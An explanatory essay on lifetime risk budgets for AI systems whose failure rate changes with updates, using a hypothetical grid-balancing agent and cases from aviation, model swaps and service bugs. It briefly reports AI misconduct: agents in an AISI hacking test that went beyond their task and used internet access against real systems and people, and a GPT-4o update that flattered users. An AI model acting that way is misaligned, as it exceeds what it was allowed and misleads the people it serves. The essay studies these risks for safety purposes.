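# Lifetime risk budgets for AI systems whose failure rate changes

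## Lifetime risk budgets and the assumption of a constant failure rate

A lifetime risk budget is a ceiling, say 1%, that a regulator or an operator sets on the probability that a system causes even one serious failure during its service. Engineers derive the allowed failure rates of aircraft parts and reactor shutdown systems from goals of this kind, and several research groups want AI systems to meet them too. The usual calculation behind a budget assumes that the system's failure rate is constant. This is a fair approximation for an aircraft part that engineers rarely change. But AI developers replace models, prompts and tools every few weeks, which makes it much less clear what the constant rate refers to.

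### Terms and a running example

A hypothetical AI agent that balances a regional electricity grid can serve as an example. Every five minutes it reads the demand and the state of the lines, then sends an instruction, such as to raise a generator's output, draw on a battery or open a switch. Its developer updates it every four weeks. A serious failure is an instruction that blacks out the region. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on quantitative guarantees for AI control systems, and its *Safeguarded AI* page gives grid balancing as one possible use.

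A *step* is one unit of operation in which the system can fail. Reliability engineers often call it a "demand". The right unit varies with the system. For the grid agent it is one instruction, while Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. *Exposure* is the number of steps that all running copies of the system take in a given period. One copy of the grid agent takes about 105,000 steps a year, so it reaches a million steps in nine and a half years, and ten copies in ten regions reach that total in less than a year.

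A *version* is one fixed configuration of model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. An *update* is any change to that configuration, such as retraining the model or adding a weather-forecasting tool, and it creates a new version. Each version of the grid agent runs for about 8,000 steps before the next one replaces it.

The *failure probability per step*, p, is the chance of a serious failure at a step, given that none has happened before. The *lifetime risk budget* is the highest total probability of a serious failure that the people responsible will accept over the whole deployment, across all versions and copies.

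### From a rate to a lifetime

If p is the same at every step, the rest is short. The agent gets through one step without a serious failure with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)^2, and through N with probability (1 − p)^N. Because p is already conditional on no earlier failure, the multiplication needs no separate assumption that steps are independent. The lifetime risk is what remains:

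risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The bound on the right holds because the chance that the *first* failure falls on any particular step is at most p, and there are N steps.

Suppose the grid agent has p = 10^-8, or one blackout per hundred million instructions on average, and is to issue a million instructions. Then Np = 0.01, which exactly uses up a 1% budget. The precise risk is 0.995%, so the approximation is very close. As the risk grows, Np overestimates it by more. For a system that fails once in 10^r steps on average, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the chance of at least one mishap at about 10% after a tenth of that many steps and 50% after seven tenths. Np would give 70% for the latter.

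Conversely, dividing the budget by the exposure gives the largest failure probability per step that the budget allows. MathPages' *Regulating Risk* does this for a requirement of less than a 1% chance of failure over 10 million operating hours, and arrives at 10^-9 per hour. That figure is also a well-known safety target in engineering.

### Where the budgets come from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large passenger aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which the agency defines as not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. This is a qualitative lifetime budget for a whole fleet. When manufacturers use numbers, the agency interprets the requirement as an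 average probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour.

The FAA traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That left 10^-7 per hour for all system failures. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10^-9 per hour.

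Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains the same figure as a budget. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the budget allows each condition a probability of about 10^-9 per hour. Each condition then has a 1% chance of occurring over the life of the fleet, the same as the grid agent's budget. The hundred conditions together would produce about one catastrophe if all of them were at the limit. Lloyd and Tye openly accept this in their 1982 handbook *Systematic Safety*, quoted in the mailing-list post *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, as one event in some thirty years for a fleet of a hundred. So "not anticipated" was always a somewhat generous reading, and how strict a budget is depends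 a great deal on whether it applies to each failure condition or to all of them together.

Lifetime risk also depends on exposure. Rushby points out that manufacturers now build some aircraft types in the thousands and airlines fly them more intensively and for longer, yet the target is still 10^-9 per flight hour. If the rate stays fixed while exposure grows, the lifetime risk grows too. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby puts the Airbus A320 family at about 10^8 flight hours. Over that many hours, a condition that only just met the target would have nearly a 10% chance of occurring. The A320 family had suffered no catastrophic software failure, however, and the FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Much of the protection comes from a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

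No one checks the 10^-9 figure by counting failures. According to Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*, random testing can measure software failure probabilities down to about 10^-4 per demand. Testing to 10^-9 per hour would take about 114,000 years. Aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that the developers specified, reviewed and tested the software with great care, though the inference from more evidence of correctness to a lower failure rate remains a matter of argument.

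In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and should meet standards at least as strict. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, and society to decide what level is acceptable. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies how to estimate such bounds when nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so that a checking program can compare them with a threshold. To turn a threshold on single actions into a lifetime limit, the risks must still be added up using the sum above. A million actions at 10^-8 each give a 1% risk, and a billion make disaster almost certain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative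 bounds to the standards for jet engines and reactors, but acknowledges that present methods cannot give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

### What the constant rate assumes

The value of p in a forecast comes from tests or past operation, and the formula applies it to future steps. This is valid only if test steps, past steps and future steps all have the same failure probability, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. Bishop and colleagues, who study how far a safe record justifies putting more autonomous vehicles on the road, write that this assumption is certain to hold only if neither the vehicle nor the way it is used changes.

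They think a constant failure rate is realistic for a driverless truck in a mine or a self-moving crane in a factory, where operators follow an old rule of leaving safety-critical functions alone, because every change undermines confidence that was expensive to build. For cars on public roads, which their makers upgrade constantly, they would apply the model only over the short periods between upgrades. The grid agent is like the cars. It takes 8,000 steps between updates, less than 1% of its planned million, so the calculation above treats about 124 different versions as one.

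Leaving the agent unchanged would not keep its failure rate constant either. A version with a clean record from the summer has not been tested on a winter peak. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles *in the same conditions*, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would change the rate. For powerful AI, they advise assuming that conditions will shift, because using the AI will itself create new situations. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues treat the evidence as expired when the model, its tools or the body of documents it draws on changes.

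The failure rate p need not be constant. An upper bound on p is enough, because the risk over N steps is then at most N times that bound. But relying on the bound would require a reason to believe it will hold for versions that nobody has built yet.

There is also some evidence on whether the failure rate stays constant within one version as an agent works through a long task. Toby Ord suggested that it might in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent fails at a fixed rate per minute of the time a human would need, then a 50% chance of completing a task of one length means a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Later fits pointed to a rate that falls during a task, and Ord dropped the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which used 10,664 recorded runs, found more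 support for it. Constant-rate decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance tended to hold up until some critical length and then collapse.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why curves of success against task length cannot settle whether the failure rate is constant. If each task has its own constant failure rate, nearly all the successes among long tasks come from those with low rates, so the pooled curve flattens out as if the agent became safer the longer it worked. Running the same task twice provides a better test. With constant rates, two successes in two runs of a one-hour task should be exactly as common as one success in a single run of a two-hour task. For five leading models in one release of data from the evaluation group METR, two successes were more common. This suggests that the rate *rises* during a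 task, unless the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty. In a second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These failures are also frequent enough to plot, whereas a rate of 10^-8 per step would produce too few to fit a curve.

### A changed rate and a changed estimate

"The failure rate went up" can mean that the true probability of failure rose, or that only the estimate of it did. Rushby explains the difference with a coin that has a fixed probability of landing heads, which the person who receives it does not know. That person can improve their estimate by tossing the coin or finding out how it was made, but neither changes the probability itself.

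Bishop and colleagues also treat a system's failure probability as a definite but unknown number. One of their examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the initial version of its control system was certain to destroy. The probability of failure was already 100% when the engineers approved the design, whatever they believed, and the flight changed only what they knew. Similarly, each month without a blackout is a reason to lower the estimate of the grid agent's p somewhat, even if p itself has not changed.

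The two cases affect a risk budget differently. Suppose that halfway through the grid agent's million steps, the engineers raise their estimate of p from 10^-8 to 10^-7. If the latest update caused the increase, the first half million steps used 0.5% of risk as planned, and the operator can go back to the previous version. If instead the engineers have discovered that their simulator never included ice storms, p may have been 10^-7 from the start. In that case, the agent has already run a risk of about 5%, five times its lifetime budget, and there is no better version to go back to.

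An update usually changes the true p, up or down, and makes the engineers less sure of it, because their evidence comes from a version that is no longer running. Even an update that makes the grid agent safer can, for a while, make it harder to show that the agent is within its budget.

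## How risk adds up when the failure probability changes

When updates change the failure probability, (1 − p)^N no longer gives the chance of getting through N steps. Each step i has its own failure probability p_i, so the chance is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N). This product shows how fast the failure probability must fall for a system to run indefinitely. It also shows that frequent updates add a risk that is easy to overlook when counting steps.

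### From a power to a product

Let p_t be the failure probability at step t. The chance of surviving the first N steps is

S_N = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_N)

As with a constant p, the steps need not be independent, because each p_t is conditional on survival so far. If a storm makes fifty consecutive instructions from the grid agent more dangerous, the corresponding fifty values of p_t are larger.

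For the first failure to fall on step t, the agent must survive t − 1 steps and then fail, which has probability S_{t−1} p_t. Adding up these chances gives the exact risk:

1 − S_N = p_1 + S_1 p_2 + S_2 p_3 + ⋯ + S_{N−1} p_N ≤ p_1 + p_2 + ⋯ + p_N

The inequality holds because no survival probability is greater than 1. For a small budget, the two sides are almost equal. If the true risk is 1%, every S is at least 0.99, so the plain sum cannot exceed 1.01%. A small budget can therefore be tracked by adding up the failure probabilities, and a dangerous month adds almost the same risk whether it comes early or late.

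### An unlimited future

A power grid has no planned last step. Over an unlimited number of steps, if every p_t is below 1, the chance of never having a serious failure stays above zero exactly when the infinite sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + ⋯ is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). Multiplying these bounds together gives

S_N ≤ e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + ⋯ + p_N))

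As the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and S_N shrinks with it.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the terms after some step M add up to less than 1/2. By the addition bound above, a system that survives to step M has a less than 1/2 chance of ever failing after that. The chance of surviving to step M, S_M, is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The system therefore has a positive chance of surviving forever, equal to at least S_M/2.

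A finite sum guarantees only that the chance of survival is above zero. To stay within a 1% budget, the sum has to be about 1% or less. The table compares three schedules for p_t, each of which adds up to about 1% over the first million steps.

| Schedule | Risk after a million steps | After a billion | After a trillion | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_t = 10^-8 | 1% | 99.995% | nearly 100% | certain failure |
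| p_t = a/t, with a ≈ 0.0007 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | certain failure |
| p_t = a/t^2, with a ≈ 0.006 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Under the schedule a/t, the system is certain to fail eventually, even though its failure probability falls towards zero. Steps 1,001 to 2,000 add at least a/2 to the sum of the failure probabilities, because each of the thousand steps adds at least a/2,000. Steps 2,001 to 4,000 also add at least a/2, as do the next 4,000, and so on, so the sum grows without limit. Under the schedule a/t², the sum is finite. Each term 1/t² after the first is smaller than 1/(t − 1) − 1/t, and these differences add up to 1, so the sum is below 2a. Its exact value is aπ²/6, or about 1.64a.

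Under a/t, however, failure is certain only over an unlimited number of steps. With the numbers in the table, the risk would not reach 50% until about 10^433 steps, which no grid will ever reach. The risk of a real deployment depends on the sum of the failure probabilities over its planned exposure. The schedule a/t^2 is also rather odd if t counts steps, because it puts 94% of all the risk on the first ten steps. It is more natural when t counts years or versions, and the same mathematics applies.

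Suppose the grid agent's failure probability halves every year while its exposure doubles because more regions adopt it. It starts with one copy, about 105,000 steps a year and p = 10^-8, so the first year adds 0.105% to the total risk. Each later year has twice the steps of the year before at half the failure probability, so it also adds 0.105%. The 1% budget runs out after nine and a half years, just as it would for a single copy that never improved. By then there are 512 copies, each with a failure probability of about 2 × 10^-11 per step. As a function of total steps, the failure probability again roughly follows the a/t schedule.

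The outcome depends on whether the failure probability falls faster than exposure grows. If the failure probability fell to a third each year while exposure doubled, each year would use two thirds as much of the budget as the year before, and the total risk would never exceed 0.32%. If the failure probability only halved each year while exposure tripled, the budget would run out early in the fifth year. So if a developer reports only that each version is twice as safe as the last, readers can't tell whether the yearly risk is rising or falling, because they don't know how fast exposure is growing.

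### A ledger of versions

As long as p stays the same within a version, there is no need to add up single steps. If version v runs for n_v steps with failure probability p_v, then

lifetime risk ≤ n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + n_3 p_3 + ⋯

The operator can keep this sum as a ledger. Here is one with a 1% budget and two possible third versions:

| Version | Failure probability per step | Steps | Budget used | Budget left |
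|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-9 | 2 million | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 × 10^-9 | 1 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3, if as safe as version 1 | 10^-9 | 4 million | 0.4% | none |
| 3, if ten times less safe | 10^-8 | 400,000 | 0.4% | none |

Version 2 ran for half as long as version 1 and used twice as much of the budget. The remaining budget allows four million steps at the old failure probability but only 400,000 at the higher one. One copy of the grid agent would take 38 years to run four million steps and just under four years to run 400,000. Ten copies would use up the 400,000 steps in less than five months. In this calculation, version 3 gets only what the earlier versions left over. Allowing it a full 1% again would be a budget reset, and the total risk could then grow by up to 1% with every version.

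The entries are estimates, so a discovery like the missing ice storms can show that the system has already exceeded its budget. If version 1's failure probability had really been 4 × 10^-9, the first two versions would have used 1.2% between them.

The correct average failure probability weights each version by the number of steps it runs. The simple average of the first two failure probabilities is 2.5 × 10^-9, which over three million steps would overstate the risk as 0.75% instead of 0.6%. The simple average would understate the risk if the less safe version had run for more steps than the safer one.

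MathPages works through a similar problem for aircraft. If a system fails only when several independent parts fail on the same flight, its risk rises with the square of the flight's length for two parts and with the fourth power for four. The average risk per flight is then higher than the risk of a flight of average length. With a realistic spread of flight lengths, it is 9% higher for two parts and 56% higher for four, differences small enough that engineers can usually ignore them. But if most flights are either very short or very long, the average risk for four parts is five times the risk of a flight of average length. If an AI agent's risk rose as steeply with task length, a developer who tested it only on tasks of average length would underestimate its average risk.

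### The risk of the update itself

The ledger treats each p_v as known when the version starts. In practice, a developer finds out later, if at all, whether an update has produced a good version or a bad one. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses. The agent was meant to report a false discovery at most 10% of the time when there was nothing to find. When researchers replaced its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5, the estimated rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%.

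Adding a sound component can also raise the error rate. In another of their examples, two statistical tests each give a false positive about 5% of the time, but an analyst who tries the second whenever the first finds nothing gets a false positive 5.87% of the time. These examples involve data analysis errors, which are much more frequent than a grid operator would tolerate, so the figures do not apply directly to grids. But the examples do show that one change to a configuration can multiply a failure rate more than ninefold.

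Suppose that each update of the grid agent has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous version, whatever the earlier updates did. The chance of at least one dangerous version in G updates is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^G

The chance that at least one update produces a dangerous version passes 50% at 35 updates, which the grid agent reaches in two years and eight months. Over the 123 updates within its million steps, the chance is 92%. To keep it below 1% for the same period, the developer would have to reduce the chance per update from 2% to about one in 12,000. The probability of a certificate error, in which a dangerous version also passes its tests, accumulates in the same way.

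The risk of a dangerous version grows with the number of updates, while the risk in the ledger grows with the number of steps. Issuing instructions half as often would halve the ledger's total for a given year but would not change the chance of a dangerous version. Updating every eight weeks instead of every four would roughly halve the expected number of dangerous versions if the larger updates were no riskier than the small ones, but they may well be riskier.

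Suppose that p is 10^-5 for a dangerous version and 10^-8 for any other version. A dangerous version then has a 7.7% chance of causing a blackout during its four weeks of service. An update has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous version, so before anyone knows which kind it has produced, it adds 2% of 7.7%, or about 0.15%, to the lifetime risk. Ordinary operation of a good version adds only 0.008%. The 1% budget therefore lasts for six versions, compared with 124 when p is constant at 10^-8.

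Even this assumes that the next update removes the fault. *SGM* (2025) proposes a statistical check for programs that edit themselves, in which every accepted edit persists into later rounds. A fault that persists this way can do damage for the rest of the deployment.

### Why drawing p often is worse than drawing it once

Each update in this example amounts to a random draw of p, with a 2% chance of 10^-5 and a 98% chance of 10^-8. The average is about 2.1 × 10^-7. Over a million steps, the lifetime risk depends a great deal on how often the draw happens:

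| How often p is drawn | Chance of at least one blackout in a million steps |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 3.0% |
| Every four weeks | 18.3% |
| At every step | 18.9% |

Summing the average p_t gives the same upper bound on the lifetime risk, 21%, in all three cases. This bound is close to the actual risk when p_t is drawn often, but far too high when it is drawn only once.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. For a function whose graph curves upwards, such as x^k with k above 1 and x between 0 and 1, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Write E for the average over the possible values of p. If p stays the same for k steps, the chance of surviving them is E[(1 − p)^k]. If it is drawn afresh at each step, the chance is (E[1 − p])^k. Jensen's inequality says that

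E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (E[1 − p])^k

The same argument works for intermediate cases, where p is redrawn every k steps. Let X = (1 − p)^k be the chance of surviving k steps with a given p. The chance of surviving two blocks of k steps is (E[X])^2 if each block has an independent draw of p, and E[X^2], which is at least as large, if both share one draw. Doubling the time between draws therefore never lowers the chance of survival.

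Only the first serious failure counts toward a budget for the probability of *any* serious failure. When the single draw is bad, the dangerous version would cause about ten blackouts in a million steps if it kept running, but those after the first don't affect the budget. Frequent draws spread the same expected number of blackouts over many more possible histories, so a blackout is usually the first in its history and counts toward the budget.

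A single draw also has the advantage that p_t falls as the agent runs without failing, because a clean record is evidence that the agent is not running a dangerous version. After 500,000 steps without a blackout, the chance that it is running one has dropped from 2% to about 0.014%, since a dangerous version would almost certainly have failed by then. The failure probability at the next step has fallen from 2.1 × 10^-7 to 1.1 × 10^-8, even though the system itself has not changed. A new draw returns this probability to 2.1 × 10^-7.

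This argument assumes that every update is a draw from the same distribution, so it does not settle whether to update. An update that repairs a known fault is less likely to be dangerous than a random draw, and developers may get better at making updates. In the example, monthly updates would do as well as a single draw if the chance of a dangerous version were about 0.2% instead of 2%. A tenfold improvement would be hard to achieve, but the developer could also reduce the damage from each dangerous version by taking it out of service sooner.

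### Copies that share a fault

Ten copies of the grid agent run the same version, so they have the same faults. The bound on total risk still holds, because adding probabilities doesn't require the events to be independent, but it may be higher than the actual risk. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of causing a blackout this year, which makes the bound 10%. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one blackout is 9.6%. If they all fail on the same rare input, and that input reaches all ten regions or none, the chance is 1%.

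By this measure, ten copies of one model look better than ten different models drawn from the same distribution, for the same reason that one draw of p is better than many. But in that 1% of cases, all ten regions lose power at once. A budget that limits only the probability of a first failure counts this the same as a blackout in one region, so it needs a second limit on how much can fail at once.

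Shared faults do more harm where engineers *multiply* probabilities. Suppose a second agent checks every instruction from the first, and each misses a dangerous instruction 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000 dangerous instructions. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, both may miss one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and conclude that multiplying component reliabilities is invalid in such cases. In this example, a ledger that takes its p_v from such a multiplication could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the addition bound would not correct the error.

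### Early work on self-modifying AI

An AI system that edits itself can go through far more updates than human engineers would make. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change it keeps as a new version that has to qualify again. Researchers studying self-modifying AI asked for a limit on the total risk long before such systems existed. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) introduced a draft paper on his research with Herreshoff about "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. He wrote that no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe should arise independently at each self-modification.

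This condition, which Yudkowsky states in words, is close to the finite-sum condition but somewhat stricter. Risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on at successive modifications would add up to only about 1.1%, even though each modification brought a new risk. It is hard to explain why the risk would keep falling tenfold.

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein says she wants a 99% chance that an AI still has its original goals after billions of rewrites. She says a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be sufficient, though not strictly necessary. Over one billion rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite adds up to 1% (10^9 × 10^-11 = 0.01).

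Both of them doubted that testing could provide such confidence. Fallenstein argued that an early rewrite has to work properly after the AI has become vastly more capable, in conditions its developers cannot simulate. They looked to mathematical proof instead. If an AI proves from the same axioms that each rewrite is safe, the main risk is that the axioms are false. This risk is taken only once, and a billion further proofs do not add to it. But if the axioms are false, all the proofs may be worthless together, like the copies with a shared fault.

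Löb's theorem also created a logical problem. To approve a successor that acts only on what it can prove, the AI must believe that what the successor proves is true, but no sufficiently strong and consistent formal system can prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this "Löbian obstacle" and left open the case of an AI that reasons with probabilities. Yudkowsky described their paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work. Today's developers mostly rely on testing rather than proof.

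Jacob Steinhardt suggested starting from martingales instead of logic. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened, equals its present value. Suppose a measure of the AI's quality lies between 0 and 1, reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe occurs and then stays there, and no update lowers its expected value. If it starts at 0.99, its average at any later time is still at least 0.99. Since it can never exceed 1, the probability that it is above 0, meaning that no catastrophe has occurred, is at least 99%, however many updates there have been.

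Fallenstein accepted that this method was more flexible than a fixed limit per rewrite, because it permits slightly larger risks in some circumstances. Most rewrites still need very high confidence, and a 99% chance of surviving forever is still possible only if the p_t add up to a finite total. Using the method would also require a measure of quality that can be calculated for a real system, and a reason to believe that updates do not lower that measure on average.

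## What changes the failure probability: updates, tools, users and attackers

The ledger gives each version a single failure probability, which is an average. The grid agent works through many quiet afternoons and a few violent storms, and it is far more likely to cause a blackout during a storm. Retraining changes the average, but worse weather, new users or an attacker can also change it, even if the agent stays the same.

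### An average over types of demand

Divide the situations that reach the system into types. Let w_i be the share of steps that belong to type i, and q_i the failure probability at a step of that type. Then

p = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + w_3 q_3 + ⋯

The shares add up to 1 and together form the *demand profile*. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses this formula to compare how often a system fails in a test environment and in service.

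Suppose that 99.9% of the grid agent's steps are ordinary, with a failure probability of 10^-9, and the other 0.1% occur during severe storms, with a failure probability of 10^-6. Then p is about 2 × 10^-9, and half of the risk comes from storms, which last only about nine hours a year. If the developer moves the agent to a region where storms fill 2% of the year, or about a week, p becomes ten times higher without any change to the agent.

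| Situation | Share of risky steps | p | Risk over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.1% | 2.0 × 10^-9 | 0.2% |
| Stormier region | 2% | 2.1 × 10^-8 | 2.1% |
| An attacker makes every step a risky one | 100% | 10^-6 | 63% |

The move alone raises the agent's risk from 0.2% to 2%, twice its 1% budget. With the attacker present, the agent uses up the budget in 10,000 steps, or about five weeks.

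Often the system and its use change together. Write q_i′ and w_i′ for the new values and Σ for a sum over all types. Then

p′ − p = Σ w_i (q_i′ − q_i) + Σ (w_i′ − w_i) q_i′

The left-hand sum is the effect of the update on the old mix of work, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the new mix. Suppose an update halves the agent's failure probability in both kinds of weather, and the developer then moves the agent to the stormier region. The update lowers p by 1.0 × 10^-9, but the move raises it by 9.5 × 10^-9, so the agent is about five times as likely to cause a blackout at an average step as it was before the update.

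The formula depends on a sensible choice of types. Salako and colleagues discuss tests that deliberately include a larger share of dangerous demand types than the system will meet in service. If the q_i are the same in both places, the system fails at least as often in the test as it will in service, so a good test result also holds for service. But the q_i are the same only if the demands *within* each type are also alike in both places. If the tests contain wind storms and the system meets ice storms in winter, the q_i for "storm" changes. Salako and colleagues add that a defect in the software that generates the tests could also change the q_i, and that the testers may be wrong about which types are dangerous. If they know this only from experience with earlier systems, the argument holds for the expected failure probability but may not hold for the particular system they are testing.

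### Retraining and model swaps

Retraining or replacing a model changes the q_i, usually not all by the same factor. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis-testing agent that became far less reliable when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5. The agent receives a claim, such as that a certain gene regulates the production of an immune protein. It designs statistical tests of the claim, writes the code to run them and combines the results. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the data so that it contained no real effects, and counted how often the agent still confirmed a claim.

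The rise from 8.2% to 78% was for claims about one immune protein. On a second benchmark, with claims from sociology, economics and other fields, the same swap raised the rate from 10.3% to 23%. The harm therefore depended heavily on the type of demand, and a developer who tested only on the second benchmark would have badly underestimated the damage on the first.

Haiku also confirmed more of the *true* claims about the immune protein than Sonnet did, 84% against 58%. Someone who tested only true claims would therefore have judged the swap an improvement. Similarly, when the researchers kept Sonnet and removed the scaffolding's check that each proposed test is relevant to the claim, the agent confirmed 90% of the true claims, but its false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 34%.

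All this happened in a system with a mathematical guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below a chosen level, here 10%, however many tests the agent runs. The proof assumes that every test is relevant to the claim and that the agent computes its statistics correctly. Replacing the model doesn't affect the proof, but a weaker model may violate its assumptions.

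A more familiar case is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

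The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. So the effect of a combined update on the q_i may be quite different from the sum of the effects of its individual changes.

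OpenAI had also tested the combined version, and most of the results were good. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard against sycophancy, since people may well prefer a model that flatters them. As with Haiku, the measure of success improved while the failure became more common.

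The version was fully in service for only about three days, but even a short-lived version can accumulate a lot of exposure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If a tenth of them had sent this version one message each, the version would have taken 50 million steps. One copy of the grid agent would need more than 470 years to take that many steps.

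### Changes around an unchanged model

In August and early September 2025, the answers of several Claude models got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another, a configuration error on some servers, corrupted the output of several models. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

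One of the bugs lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's incident report from the time, *Model output quality* (2025). The company's own checks did not catch the problems right away. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that numerous user complaints helped the engineers find them. The symptoms differed between models and types of chip, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

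A version includes the software that serves the model, so each of these bugs created a new version, and for a while several versions ran at once. The weighted average applies here too, with servers in place of demand types. If 16% of the grid agent's requests went to faulty servers, where a blackout was a hundred times as likely, the overall p would rise by a factor of 0.84 + 0.16 × 100, or about 17.

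A similar problem arose the next spring, this time in the scaffolding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to products built on Claude, including the programming agent Claude Code. In one, made in March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent does before it answers, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Anthropic reversed the change a month later, after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

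The second change was supposed to save time when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, by deleting the agent's old reasoning once. Instead, a bug deleted it again at every later turn, and the agent increasingly forgot the reasons for its actions. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this. The company took over a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A test that always begins with a new session gives resumed sessions a share of zero, so repeating it would provide no information about their q_i.

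Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

None of these faults was serious enough to count against a lifetime budget, and we can infer little about disasters from a 3% drop on a programming test. But they still matter for deciding what to certify, because if the developer of the grid agent certified only the trained model, all six changes could have taken place without anyone asking for a new certificate.

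### Tools, computation and the harm within reach

Better tools and more computation usually make an agent more successful, and fewer mistakes mean a lower q_i. They can also turn a harmless mistake into a serious failure. It helps to split q_i into two factors:

q_i = a_i h_i

Here a_i is the chance that the agent attempts something dangerous at a step of type i, and h_i is the chance that such an attempt ends in a serious failure. Suppose the grid agent tries to open the wrong switch once in 10,000 steps, and an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe switching, stops all but one in 100,000 of these attempts. Then q_i is 10^-4 × 10^-5 = 10^-9. Suppose an update then makes the agent try this a tenth as often, so the developer lets it override the interlock in an emergency. If one attempt in a hundred now gets through, q_i rises a hundredfold to 10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7, although a test that counted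 only attempts would show a tenfold improvement.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking abilities, because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used this access against real systems and people. In a sealed environment, the same behavior would have been only a bad test result. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began to monitor the tests as they ran.

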